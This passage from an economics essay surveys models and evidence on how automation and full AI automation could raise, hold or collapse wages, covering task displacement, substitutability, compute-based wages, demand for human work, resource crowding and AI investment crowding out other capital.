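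Their model includes the benefit from higher productivity and the "ripple effects" of displaced workers competing for other groups' jobs. They estimate that automation lowered the real wages of men without a high-school diploma by 8.8%, and of women without one by 2.3%. Workers with postgraduate degrees lost few tasks to machines. The productivity gains were modest, so they did little to compensate the groups that lost the most tasks.

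This doesn't contradict Caselli and Manning, whose proof that every kind of worker gains assumes that people can move freely between kinds of work. Someone who left school at 16 can't easily get a postgraduate degree, even in 36 years.

### Expert and routine parts of a job

Losing tasks to machines does not always lower pay in an occupation, because the remaining tasks may be harder and better paid. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, explain this by assuming that each worker must do every task in the job that has not been automated. A more expert worker can do everything a less expert one can, but not the other way round, so the hardest remaining task determines who can do the job.

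That is why, in their account, computers raised accounting clerks' pay but lowered inventory clerks' pay. Accounting clerks lost simple tasks, such as recording transactions, and kept the problem-solving that fewer people were qualified to do. Inventory clerks lost the more expert tasks, such as calculating prices and checking records, and kept counting and stocking shelves. The pay of Britain's handloom weavers also fell, partly because many workers entered the trade, which was easy to learn.

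Accounting clerks and inventory clerks together show how average pay can rise while median pay falls. Between 1980 and 2018, typical hourly pay in constant dollars rose from $13.07 to $18.17 for accounting clerks and fell from $14.30 to $12.43 for inventory clerks. Over the same period, the number of accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while the number of inventory clerks rose from about 540,000 to 1.48 million. Assuming everyone earned the typical wage for their occupation, average pay across the two groups rose by 11%. Median pay fell by 5%, because the median worker was an accounting clerk in 1980 and an inventory clerk in 2018.

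To check that these occupations were not special cases, Autor and Thompson compared official descriptions of American jobs from 1977 and 2018. They counted a task as expert if its description used words that are rare in ordinary English and belong to a particular field, such as plumbing or engineering. Across 303 occupations, relative pay rose and employment fell where inexpert tasks disappeared, and the reverse happened where expert tasks disappeared. Separately, employment and pay rose in occupations that gained tasks overall, while employment fell in those that lost tasks but pay did not.

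Employment of accounting clerks may also have fallen because businesses needed only a limited amount of bookkeeping, an alternative explanation that Autor and Thompson accept as plausible. Lower pay in an occupation doesn't prove that anyone in it took a pay cut. A shelf-stacker who moves from an $11 job into inventory work at $12.43 earns more, even though such newcomers lower the occupation's average pay.

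Autor and Thompson (2026) point out in *Beyond Job Displacement* that generative AI could make some jobs more exclusive and, at the same time, open others to less expert workers. Barr cites an experiment in which AI cut the time graduates needed for writing tasks by 40% and improved quality by 18%, with the largest gains among the weakest writers. He presents this as a way AI could reduce inequality. That may be right, but if weaker writers can now do the work of good ones, the good ones face more competition and may earn less.

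### When more capital helps only some workers

Trammell gives an example in which automation makes a few workers rich and leaves everyone else's pay where it was. There are two groups of workers, and nobody can move between them. Output is

*Y* = (√(*AK*) + √(*B*₁*L*₁))² + *B*₂*L*₂.

*K* is the amount of capital and *A* its productivity. *L*₁ and *L*₂ are the hours that the two groups work, and *B*₁ and *B*₂ are their productivities. Capital can produce output even if nobody works, so this is a fully automated economy. Multiplying out the square gives

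*Y* = *AK* + 2√(*AK* × *B*₁*L*₁) + *B*₁*L*₁ + *B*₂*L*₂.

The second term on the right contains both capital and the first group's labour, so more capital makes those workers more productive. The last term does not contain capital at all. Under competition, each group earns its marginal product:

- wage of the first group = *B*₁ + √(*AK* × *B*₁/*L*₁);
- wage of the second group = *B*₂.

Suppose 10 people belong to the first group and 90 to the second, and *B*₁ and *B*₂ are both $20 an hour. If there is initially enough capital for the first group to earn $40, further accumulation has these effects:

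| Amount of capital | Output per hour of work | First group's wage | Second group's wage | Average wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | $26 | $40 | $20 | $22 | 85% |
| 9 times as much | $50 | $80 | $20 | $26 | 52% |
| 100 times as much | $260 | $220 | $20 | $40 | 15% |

With 100 times as much capital, output per hour is ten times as high and the average wage is 82% higher, but 90% of workers earn the same as before. If that group were 99% of workers, their pay would still be unchanged, though the average would rise less.

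The $20 figure doesn't follow from the model. The arrival of full automation could itself raise or lower *B*₂, and Trammell considers the overall effect on the second group ambiguous. Once the economy works this way, though, neither more capital nor better capital can help that group.

Retraining can close the pay gap between the two groups. If all 100 people could do the first group's work, then with 100 times the initial capital everyone would earn about $83 an hour. The second group's pay would quadruple, and the first group's would fall by more than half, from $220. The first group would therefore have a strong reason to keep others out, for example through licensing rules. But if the difference between the groups is a talent that most people lack, training will not close the gap.

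### Income follows ownership

A falling labour share makes people's incomes depend more on what they own, even if no wage falls. In the United States, ownership is very concentrated. According to the Federal Reserve's 2025 survey, as EconoTimes reports, the wealthiest tenth of households held nearly three quarters of the country's wealth, and the bottom half held about 2%. The top 1% held about a third. The median household had $215,000 in wealth, while a household needed $16.3 million to be in the top 1%.

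Much of the median household's wealth is in its home, which doesn't earn a share of company profits. Households between the middle and the top tenth owned only 17% of publicly traded shares by value. This helps to explain why the wealth gap has widened as share prices have risen. Median wealth among the richest tenth of families rose by 31% between 2022 and 2025, to $3.6 million, while the youngest families became poorer (Rugaber, 2026, *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds*). In another Federal Reserve series, the top 1% held 31.7% of wealth in the third quarter of 2025. *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) describes this as part of a rise to the highest concentration since the Second World War.

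To see what this concentration does to incomes, take the break-even case in which the labour share falls from 60% to 40% while output per hour rises by half. Total wages don't change. Suppose each group receives capital income in proportion to its wealth, and the shares of wages are those in the table:

| Households, by wealth | Share of wages | Share of wealth | Income before | Income after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
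| Top tenth | 30% | 75% | $48.00 | $85.50 |
| Next 40% | 50% | 23% | $39.20 | $50.70 |
| Bottom half | 20% | 2% | $12.80 | $13.80 |
| All | 100% | 100% | $100.00 | $150.00 |

Nobody becomes poorer, but income rises by 78% for the top tenth and by only 8% for the bottom half. The top tenth's share of all income rises from 48% to 57%.

The survey makes wealth look more concentrated than it is, because it leaves out the value of future state pensions. Sylvain Catherine, Max Miller and Natasha Sarin found in *Social Security and Trends in Wealth Inequality* that counting these pensions removes most of the increase in top wealth shares over three decades. But a tax on wages pays for most of Social Security, the American state pension. If the labour share falls, that tax raises less relative to the economy, and the pensions become harder to finance just as people come to depend on them more.

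### Wealth and political power

Some economists worry more about who will govern than about consumption. Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, expects AI to slow wage growth rather than cause mass unemployment. He argues that because a few people own most capital, a falling labour share also gives them more political influence, which they can use to protect their wealth. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine take the argument further in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They compare a government funded by AI to one funded by oil, which can neglect its citizens because it doesn't need their work or the taxes on it.

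It is hard to measure how much political influence money already buys. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, 2014) compared American policy with opinion polls on 1,779 proposals and found that the views of the rich mattered considerably, while those of average citizens had almost no independent effect. But middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about 90% of the proposals. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, 2017), a reanalysis, found that the rich got their way only 53% of the time when the two groups disagreed. This advantage is much smaller than the original result suggests, although neither study can show what wealthy people achieve by keeping a proposal off the agenda.

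Replying to a reader who raised the political worry, Trammell guesses that most people will eventually live on investments or redistribution even if wages stay high. He thinks full automation could lead to so much redistribution that incomes become more equal than they are now. Governments tolerate inequality today partly because high taxes may discourage productive people from working, but robots don't need an incentive to work. He expects most people to care more about a huge supply of new goods and much longer lives than about being relatively poor.

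Taxing robots could still discourage people from building them, and owners can move capital abroad more easily than most workers can emigrate. A larger problem is that people with power may not agree to redistribution even when it is cheaper. Norway could put its oil revenue into a public fund partly because it was already a stable democracy when it found the oil. By the same reasoning, voters have a better chance of securing a claim on the income from AI while employers and governments still depend on their work.

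## Full automation with wages that hold or rise

Employers depend on people's work because machines can't yet do all of it. Under full automation they could, but output would also rise enormously, so the wage could rise, stay level or fall even with a labour share near zero. Many people assume that wages would collapse, reasoning that nobody would pay a person $30 an hour for something a robot does for the price of some electricity.

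Trammell adds a cost condition to the definition of full automation. Machines must be able to produce everything people consume for less than people now earn for the same work. He also assumes that investors build a great many machines and that people's productivity doesn't change, so that any change in the wage comes from automation.

### When machines and people still complement each other

At present, adding machines without adding workers can raise output only up to a limit, because factories produce little with hardly anyone to run them. Full automation removes that limit, but people may still be useful alongside the machines. Trammell illustrates this with

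*Y* = (√(*AK*) + √(*BL*))².

*K* is the amount of capital, *L* the hours of work, and *A* and *B* their productivities. Returns to scale are constant, and if nobody works, output is *AK*. The elasticity of substitution is 2, so capital and labour are gross substitutes but not perfect ones, and the wage is

*w* = (√(*AK*) + √(*BL*)) × √(*B*/*L*).

With *B* and *L* both set to 1, this simplifies to √(*AK*) + 1, and output is the square of the wage:

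| Effective capital, *AK* | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 100 | 121 | 11 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 10,201 | 101 | 1% |

When effective capital rises from 1 to 100, output grows thirtyfold and the wage more than fivefold, while the labour share falls from 50% to about 9%. Capital accumulation raises the wage whenever σ is finite, and this familiar result also holds under full automation.

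The labour share would reach zero only if capital grew without limit, which Albrecht doubts would happen. Investors keep adding capital only while its return covers depreciation plus a reward for waiting, which he puts at 3–5% a year, and fast progress in AI raises depreciation by making last year's machines obsolete. Suppose savers want 4%, machines lose 30% of their value each year, and a machine working without people produces 30% of its own cost in a year. In Trammell's formula, investors then stop adding capital when effective capital is about 56 times effective labour. The labour share settles at 12% and the wage at 8.5, still four times its level in the first row of the table. Obsolescence therefore keeps the labour share from falling further, but it also keeps wages below the level they would reach with more capital.

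### When robots are perfect substitutes

If a robot can replace a person in everything, at a fixed rate, the formula becomes

*Y* = *AK* + *BL*.

The wage is now *B* however much capital there is, so adding capital no longer raises it. An hour of work still adds *B* to output, although Albrecht describes labour as worthless in this case. If effective labour is 1 and effective capital rises from 1 to 100, the labour share falls from 50% to 1% and the wage does not change.

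The outcome then depends on how large *B* is. Trammell shows that firms would go on building the equipment that makes people productive, because robots need it too. A robot driver needs a lorry, and a robot surgeon needs an operating theatre. *B* is therefore larger than the very little a person could produce with bare hands.

Take a worker who earns $60,000 a year and uses $400,000 of equipment, which costs 10% of its price, or $40,000, to use for a year. Firms always spend 60% of their costs on labour, human or robotic, and 40% on equipment. At these prices, a robot that costs $600,000 to build is exactly as expensive as a person. The effect on wages depends on what robots actually cost:

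- **$600,000.** Investors build robots and equip them as well as people. Output grows, everyone has as much equipment as before, and the wage stays at $60,000.
- **$1.2 million.** Nobody builds robots until ordinary productivity growth has raised the wage to $120,000.
- **$300,000.** Firms buy robots at once, and money that would have gone into equipment goes into robots instead. Equipment per worker, human or robotic, falls to $200,000, and the wage falls to about $45,000.

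In the last case, more investment doesn't restore the wage, because investors add robots and equipment in the same proportion. The return on capital stays about 50% above its old level, so Caselli and Manning's proof that workers gain, which assumes a constant cost of capital, doesn't apply here.

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, compare the arrival of robots to immigration. If immigrants have the same skills as existing workers, wages return to their old level once investors have equipped the newcomers. If their skills differ, the two groups gain from trade and existing workers' total pay rises, although workers in some occupations may lose.

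Trammell's natural benchmark is therefore no change in the wage, and *B* can be arbitrarily high if robots take enough capital to build. But his definition of full automation requires robots to be cheaper than people at today's prices. In the equipment example, robots that cheap lower the wage unless something else raises it.

General technical progress could keep wages steady or raise them. Trammell and Korinek use almost the same model and find that, once robots are in use, the wage rises with overall productivity and falls as robots get cheaper to build. If equipment makes up 40% of costs, a tenfold fall in the cost of robots cuts the wage by 60%, and overall productivity must rise 2.5-fold to restore it. At 1% a year that takes about 90 years, but it might take far less if machines also do the research.

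Economists can't determine *B* from current data because, as Trammell and Korinek point out, they can't observe the productivity of labour separately from the other numbers in a production function. Several versions of the function fit today's economy equally well but imply quite different wages under full automation, so a forecast that wages will settle at a particular level mostly reflects the version its author chose.

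### Returns to scale

Trammell summarises the effect of abundant, productive capital on the wage in a table that crosses returns to scale with substitutability:

| Returns to scale | Gross but imperfect substitutes | Perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Decreasing | could rise or fall | falls |
| Constant | rises | stays at *B*, which could be above or below today's wage |
| Increasing | rises | rises |

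Increasing returns raise wages because more robots, like more people, allow more specialisation. Decreasing returns lower wages because robots crowd people out of something scarce, such as land. In the top left cell, crowding lowers the wage while the remaining complementarity raises it.

The worry that robots running on cheap electricity will push down wages makes sense for a single occupation. If many robots enter translation, translations become cheap relative to everything else, and so does a translator's time. If robots enter every occupation at once and returns to scale are constant, there is more of everything, and nothing becomes cheap relative to the rest. A unit of electricity can then produce a great deal, so the owner of the power station can charge a lot for it and get rich without making the translator poorer.

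The table assumes that all workers are alike and that all capital is alike. Different kinds of workers can fare very differently, as in Trammell's example with two groups. Wages can also fall, even under constant returns, if firms shift capital from equipping workers to machines that operate without them.

### Wages set by the cost of compute

People may still do some work even when machines can do all of it. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out which jobs would remain and what they would pay. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as knowing how to do every kind of work with some finite amount of compute. That includes physical work, which computers would do by controlling machines, and in principle even therapy, where a system that knew the patient perfectly and was available at any hour might make up for its lack of a human touch, though it might need a vast amount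 of compute. He also assumes that compute keeps growing without limit.

Restrepo divides work into *bottleneck* and *supplementary* work. The economy can't keep growing without more bottleneck work, unless the price of that work rises without limit. Probable examples are producing food and energy, moving goods, defence and science. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount while everything else grows, and its price stays within bounds. He suggests hospitality, crafts, design, customer support and perhaps academic economics as examples.

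Firms eventually automate all bottleneck work. If people still did one kind of bottleneck work, the fixed supply of that work would hold back the rest of the economy, and its price would rise until automating it was worthwhile, however much compute that took. Some supplementary work may stay with people for good.

If all work is a bottleneck, output in the long run is

*Y* = *v* × (*Q* + *H*),

where *Q* is the amount of compute, *H* is the compute it would take to replace every worker, and *v* is the output from one unit of compute. People and compute now add to output separately, instead of multiplying each other's effect. Supplementary work left to people adds a further amount that doesn't grow with compute.

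Suppose a unit of compute adds $5 of output an hour and ten units can replace a worker. Employing that worker frees ten units for other uses, so the worker earns $50 an hour. With 100 workers and 1,000 units of compute, output is $10,000 an hour and the labour share is 50%. If compute grows to 99,000 units, output rises to $500,000 an hour and the labour share falls to 1%, but the wage is still $50 an hour.

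People who can do several kinds of bottleneck work choose the one that would take the most compute to replace, because it pays best. People in supplementary jobs earn less than it would cost to replace them, because otherwise firms would automate those jobs too.

Fortune (2026) reported this as an argument that most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough. Restrepo more cautiously calls it an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work is supplementary. If none of it is, machines end up doing some of every kind of work. Leaving a supplementary job to people would not make it lucrative either, because its pay can't rise above the cost of the compute that could do it.

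The labour share could become very small. Restrepo cites an estimate that total compute might eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second. The estimates he uses for a single brain imply about 10²⁵ to 10²⁸ for all human brains combined. These numbers are extremely speculative, but the labour share would be negligible even if they were wrong by a factor of a trillion.

### Why comparative advantage protects the wage but not the share

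Economists often answer fears about automation with David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. Under this principle, even a country that is worse than its trading partners at producing everything gains by specialising in what it is least bad at and trading for the rest. By analogy, people should always have work they can sell, even if machines are better at everything.

In Restrepo's model, wages hold or rise under full automation. Suppose replacing an hour of a nurse's time takes ten units of compute on the ward but only two in the records office. Machines can do both jobs, but the nurse earns five times as much on the ward because working there saves five times as much compute. Better machines don't drive that pay to zero, because compute has other valuable uses.

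But the principle doesn't mean that only people will do nursing. If machines did only the record-keeping and people did all the nursing, the supply of records would grow every year while the supply of nursing stayed the same. Restrepo argues that this imbalance can't be efficient if nursing is a bottleneck, so machines eventually do some nursing as well. Similarly, in Ricardo's theory, a very large country trading with a small one typically produces both goods and sets their relative price. The small country gains from trade but receives only a small share of the world's income.

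### Wages during and after the change

In Restrepo's basic model, wages eventually level off even though the economy grows without limit. In an extension where compute also does scientific research, wages can keep rising, because research raises *v*, the output from each unit of compute, and so raises the value of the compute that a worker saves. Suppose compute grows by 30% a year, and new ideas become harder to find at a rate that makes technology grow a third as fast as compute. Technology and wages then grow by 10% a year and output by 40%, so the labour share still falls towards zero.

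Restrepo also considers two extreme paths to full automation. In one, firms know how to automate a job but must wait for enough compute, and total wages rise throughout the transition. People gradually leave each task as machines take it over, and their pay may dip for a while before recovering.

If compute is plentiful but people don't yet know how to automate some tasks, pay moves in jumps. Workers who do the last of these tasks become very valuable, because everyone needs their work and no machine can do it. When someone works out how to automate their final task, their wage suddenly drops to the cost of the compute that replaces them, and total wages can fall too. A radiologist might therefore be paid very well for some years just before a sudden pay cut.

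### Higher than which wage?

Restrepo also proves that total wages are higher with AGI than before it. The argument is that people could always set up a zone without AGI and produce there as they used to. With constant returns to scale, a small group in the zone would produce as much per person as before. A competitive economy uses workers where they add most, so if people stay outside the zone, they must be earning at least that much.

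This proof starts from an economy with no compute and no automation. Today's economy is already partly automated, and its wages depend on that automation. *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's paper (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian, 2025), therefore considers it unclear whether workers would gain by moving from partial to full automation.

The earlier equipment example shows how the proof can hold while workers lose. When robots cost $300,000, the wage falls from $60,000 to about $45,000. Workers who retreated to a zone without robots would still need $400,000 of equipment each, which now costs about $61,000 a year to rent instead of $40,000. Each worker produces $100,000, so only about $39,000 would be left for pay. They can't go back to the old wage because it depended on the old price of equipment. The proof guarantees only what people could earn without inputs that machines also use.

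Restrepo's distinction between two transitions helps answer part of the objection. If a lack of compute delays automation, total wages rise from any point in the transition, including a partly automated one. But if a lack of know-how delays it, pay can fall below its present level.

Thompson and colleagues also object to the assumption of constant returns because rare minerals and other materials might limit output even if compute were abundant. Restrepo concedes that his argument fails if AGI and people compete for such inputs, though he expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy. He also notes that the combined income from labour and scarce resources would still rise, but that would be of little help to people who own no land.

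The other objection is that richer people spend a larger fraction of their income on things like health care, education and entertainment. Constant returns rule this out because Restrepo's production function covers consumers' tastes as well as technology, so people who become twice as rich buy twice as much of everything.

Thompson and colleagues also question whether compute will keep growing so fast, since chip performance per dollar is improving more slowly than it once did. If compute levelled off, the labour share would stop falling. Compute showed little sign of levelling off when Trammell and Korinek revised their survey in 2025. They cite an estimate that the combined capacity of Nvidia's chips had doubled about every ten months for six years.

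### Would people still pay for human work?

Thompson and colleagues point out that no amount of compute seems able to replace an athlete, because the audience wants to see a person struggle and win. If people want enough things that only people can provide, the labour share could survive full automation.

Trammell and Korinek describe a case in which robots build more robots without human labour, but making consumer goods always takes both machinery and labour, and labour gets 60% of the spending. If the number of machines doubles every year, consumption and wages both grow by about 32% a year, and labour keeps its 60%. Trammell and Korinek set this case aside because it requires an elasticity of substitution between machinery and labour of exactly 1 in consumer goods. With any higher elasticity, the labour share falls to zero.

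A mild taste for human work could have an even stronger effect. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell describes consumers whose satisfaction is

*u* = 10(1 − *e*^(−*K*)) + (1 − *e*^(−*L*)).

*K* is now the amount of machine-made goods per person and *L* the amount of human-made ones. Machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human-made goods at most one, so people could live very well without any human work. But they tire of machine-made goods as they get more of them, and there is never more than one worker per person. If *L* stays at 1, human work gets 9% of spending when *K* is 1, 52% when *K* is 5 and 99% when *K* is 10. Once each doubling of machine-made goods cuts their price by more than half, people spend less on them in total, and eventually most of their money goes on human-made goods such as concerts and football.

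Trammell nevertheless expects the labour share to approach zero, for three main reasons. One is that human work won't be the only scarce thing. Natural beaches, historical objects and fast routes through crowded airspace will be scarce too, and countries may spend without limit on weapons because the aim is to have more than the enemy. In the United States, mining alone accounts for 1.2% of GDP, while wages in arts, entertainment and recreation come to less than 0.6%.

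Enjoying human work also takes time. Many people already prefer a driverless taxi to one with a driver, and they wouldn't choose the driver even for a free ride if the driverless taxi was better. If machine-made entertainment becomes extremely good, spending an evening at a merely good human concert will mean giving up a much better one, even when the ticket is free.

Finally, the formula holds the range of machine-made goods fixed, but inventors keep adding to it. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 who didn't foresee cars and telephones could have wrongly predicted that people would soon have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Similarly, the original Coca-Cola's share of American soft-drink sales fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20%, even though nobody made a perfect copy, because other firms kept inventing drinks that some people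 liked better.

The economist Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, thinks the human part of the economy will remain substantial, though he accepts that labour's share may shrink. He expects spending to shift to a "relational sector", including teaching, nursing, therapy and hospitality, in which the worker is part of what the customer buys. About 40% of American workers were farmers in 1900 and under 2% are now, mainly because people who have enough to eat spend additional income on other things. Imas argues that the same will happen to anything machines can make cheaply. Starbucks tried to run its cafés with fewer staff and more automation, but concluded that customers stayed longer when there was more personal service, and began to hire more baristas.

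He also has evidence from an experiment in which people bid for art prints. Being told that a print was the only copy raised its value by 44% if a person had made it, but by only 21% if AI had. This suggests that people see AI-made objects as reproducible even when they are unique. The experiment doesn't show how much people would pay for human nursing if a robot nurse were better and far cheaper.

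In an exchange below the essay, Trammell and Imas found that they disagreed mainly about two things. One is how much to count as human work in this sense. Trammell's examples are mostly performers, and people have spent almost nothing on performers throughout history. Imas counts whole service industries, which employ nearly 50 million Americans. He argues that as machines take over the routine parts of these jobs, customers will come to pay for the human part.

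The other question is whether the spending of today's rich predicts how everyone will spend later. The rich buy a lot of personal service, and Imas treats this as evidence because they could buy machine-made alternatives instead. Trammell replies that the medieval rich also spent heavily on personal service, and that ordinary people today are in many ways richer than they were but spend less on it because they have better things to buy.

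Trammell's argument about the distant future is stronger than Imas's. Most patients have never had the choice of an equally good machine, so the present size of the care industry is evidence of demand for care, but not of demand for human carers. Joachim Hubmer's *The Race Between Preferences and Technology* also supports Trammell. It found that richer American households spend a larger fraction of their budgets on labour-intensive goods, yet the national labour share fell as the country grew richer, because the effect of technology outweighed the change in spending. But none of this rules out a labour share of, say, 10% or 20% for a very long time, which would be enough for Imas's argument.

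Who is right matters less for pay. If output per hour grew a hundredfold while the labour share fell from 60% to 1%, the average wage would still rise by two thirds. Trammell and Korinek note that horses and sailing boats have become a tiny part of transport, yet total spending on them hasn't gone to zero. Human services could likewise become a tiny part of a huge economy and still pay well. But the pay might be very unequal. If a few famous singers and footballers collected most of the money, even a sizeable labour share would do little for other people who needed a wage.

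## How full automation could make wages collapse

Wages hold up under full automation if land, energy and materials stay plentiful, firms keep equipping people as well as robots, and investment keeps pace with automation. If any of these conditions fails, the average wage can fall sharply even while output grows rapidly.

### Machines that compete for land and energy

Suppose robots can replace people in everything, but both need land and nobody can make more of it. Trammell gives an example which, with people's productivity set to 1, is

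*Y* = √(*AK* + *L*).

Doubling both capital and labour now raises output by only 41%, because each worker and each robot has half as much land. The wage is 1/(2√(*AK* + *L*)), so every additional robot lowers it. With *L* set to 1:

| Effective capital, *AK* | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.354 | 25% |
| 100 | 10.05 | 0.050 | 0.5% |

Output rises sevenfold and the wage falls by 86%. Landowners receive half of output in both rows, so they become seven times richer.

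Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay for the research institute Epoch AI, argues that AGI could push pay below what a person needs to stay alive. For thousands of years before the Industrial Revolution, land was scarce and technology improved slowly, so population growth kept wages near subsistence. When wages fell below that level, people starved, and the smaller workforce pushed wages back up. AI workers would remove this floor because they need only energy and hardware, and they could bid up the price of land until a person's pay no longer bought enough food.

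Barnett thinks new technology could outweigh this crowding for many years, even after firms use AI for all kinds of work. But it can't do so for ever. If productivity grew by just 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would rise by a factor of about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Barnett's personal guess is that wages have about a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence before 2045 and a 2 in 3 chance before 2125. Physical limits that may be thousands of years away do little to support the 2045 estimate, which depends more on whether AI systems multiply faster than the buildings and equipment they work with.

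Comparative advantage doesn't rule out such low wages, as Barnett points out, because it sets no minimum for how much people gain from trade.

Workers facing full automation are usually compared to horses. In *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, Ricardo imagined a farmer who employs a hundred men and finds that he could produce more by feeding horses the food that fifty of the men eat. He replaces those fifty men with horses, and the men are worse off unless the farm's income grows enough to employ them as well. A century later, engines replaced the horses. American farms had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960, because most had come to cost more to keep than their work was worth. In *Robots Are Us*, Benzel, Kotlikoff and colleagues (2020) ask whether smart machines will make people obsolete in the same way. In their model, under some conditions,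 displaced workers can't afford what the machines produce.

Unlike horses, people can own shares in the companies that automate their work, and they can vote for public pensions. Barnett, like Trammell, thinks people could live comfortably on investments or redistribution. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people much better off in this way.

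The main objection to the scarcity argument is that natural resources earn only a small share of income today, so Trammell considers crowding a weak force. In the example above, land's share is 50%. If it is smaller, the same hundredfold increase in capital does much less damage:

| Resource owners' share of output | Effect on the wage |
|---|---|
| 50% | down 86% |
| 10% | down 32% |
| 5% | down 18% |

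With a share of 5%, crowding would lower the wage by only about 1.3% a year even if the combined amount of capital and labour grew by 30% a year. Fairly ordinary technical progress could make up for that.

This calculation assumes that the resource share stays the same however scarce resources become. If it is hard to run machines on less land or energy, the share will rise as machines multiply, and the wage will fall faster. So far the resource share has tended to fall with industrial growth, as land's share of income did in Britain. But Trammell claims only that crowding is weak near present conditions, and conditions would be very different with a million times as many machines.

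In comments on Trammell's essay, Barnett observed that he and Trammell had reached almost the same conditions for falling wages. Trammell replied that he might be more pessimistic than Barnett, because wages can also fall when resources are plentiful.

### Capital drawn away from workers

In the two-input models, more capital never lowers the wage as long as returns to scale are constant. Trammell finds that economists often carry this result over to full automation and forget that it assumes only one kind of capital. He gives a counterexample, which with equal weights on capital and labour is

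*Y* = *A*(1 − *z*)*K* + √(*zK* × *L*).

Firms use a fraction *z* of their capital to equip workers and put the rest into machines that need no people. An extra unit of capital in these machines always adds *A* to output. An extra unit used to equip workers adds ½√(*L*/*zK*), which falls as workers get more equipment. Firms move capital between the two uses until an extra unit adds the same in both. If *L* is 1, workers then have 1/(4*A*²) units of equipment, and the wage is 1/(4*A*).

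Here is the result with 100 units of capital:

| Productivity of the automated sector, *A* | Capital used by workers | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100 | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 25 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 6.25 | 21.3 | 1.25 | 6% |

In the first row, firms are only just willing to leave all their capital with workers. Each time the automated sector's productivity doubles, workers lose three quarters of their equipment and half their pay. More capital doesn't raise the wage, because all of the extra goes into the automated sector. In the last row, ten times as much capital would raise output to about 201 but leave the wage at 1.25. Sachs, Benzell and Lagarda (2018), in *A One-Sector Model of Robotic Immiserization*, find the same effect in a model with almost the same structure.

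The wage falls only because people's productivity does not grow. If each hour of work becomes *B* times as effective, the wage is *B*/(4*A*), so doubling both *A* and *B* leaves it unchanged. Trammell writes that wages rise if the two technologies improve at the same rate, which is true if capital's weight in the work people do is below one half. At exactly one half, wages stay the same. With a more realistic weight of 0.4, people's productivity must grow at least two thirds as fast as the automated sector's to keep wages from falling. The outcome therefore depends on whether AI improves the tools people use or mainly the machines that work without people.

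Ricardo worried about a similar diversion of capital two centuries ago. He told Parliament in 1819 that machinery would not hurt workers, but he changed his mind within two years and added a chapter on machinery to his *Principles* (Krugman 2026, *Technology, Capital and Skills*).

In Ricardo's example, a capitalist has £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools. The other £13,000 is food and other necessities, enough to pay the workers for a year. They normally produce £15,000 of necessities, which leaves a profit of £2,000. One year, half of the workers build a machine worth £7,500 instead, while the other half produce £7,500 of necessities. The capitalist is as rich as before, but after the usual £2,000 for personal spending, only £5,500 is left to pay workers the following year, so demand for labour drops by 58%.

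Ricardo qualified this conclusion. For simplicity, he had assumed that machines were invented suddenly, but real machines arrive gradually and are funded mostly from new savings. Cheaper goods also make it easier for capitalists to save, and he expected those savings to restore demand for labour eventually. He opposed discouraging machinery because capital would then go abroad and employ nobody at home.

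### Is AI investment displacing other investment?

The economist Paul Krugman thinks AI is now diverting capital much as Ricardo described. In *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?*, Krugman (2026) cites Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate that a typical large campus for training AI costs about $8.2 billion. Once built, it employs 50 to 150 people. The United States has about $700,000 of buildings, equipment and other fixed assets per worker, so the same money could equip more than 10,000 workers elsewhere. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the largest data-centre companies to spend over $10 trillion through 2032. Krugman calculates that this capital will employ about ten million fewer people than it would have in other industries. He expects the weaker demand for labour to push wages down rather than add ten million people to unemployment.

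Pay would fall considerably but not collapse if $10 trillion of AI spending replaced other investment dollar for dollar and AI did nothing for the productivity of workers elsewhere. At $700,000 of assets per worker, roughly 160 million workers have $112 trillion of capital to work with, so they would lose about 9% of it. In the standard two-input model with a capital share of 0.4, that loss lowers the average wage by about 4% if the elasticity of substitution is 1, and by about 7% if it is 0.5.

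Both assumptions are doubtful. A power station also employs few people for its cost, but its electricity makes millions of others more productive. A data centre can likewise serve as equipment for an accountant or engineer hundreds of miles away. The number of jobs per dollar spent on a data centre therefore doesn't show whether AI complements labour or replaces it.

Some evidence suggests that AI is replacing other investment. Krugman (2026), in *AI Versus Everything Else*, argues that with unemployment fairly low, AI companies can borrow as much as they do only by driving up interest rates. Higher rates affect them much less than builders of houses, offices and factories, because chips lose their value so quickly that interest is a small part of their yearly cost. Since the beginning of 2023, business investment in information technology and software has grown as a percentage of GDP, while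 other investment has shrunk. Data centres also compete with other industries for electricity and memory chips.

This didn't happen in the technology boom of the 1990s, when other investment rose too. Krugman attributes the difference mainly to foreign money, which poured into the United States then but hasn't now.

Economists at Goldman Sachs find a much smaller effect, according to Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect* (2026). They estimate that AI borrowing has raised other companies' interest costs by only 0.05 percentage points and may have reduced investment outside AI by $10 billion. Losing that much capital would lower American workers' wages by about 0.01 per cent at most. The economists do, however, see data centres pulling builders away from other projects, because profit margins on data-centre construction are more than twice as high.

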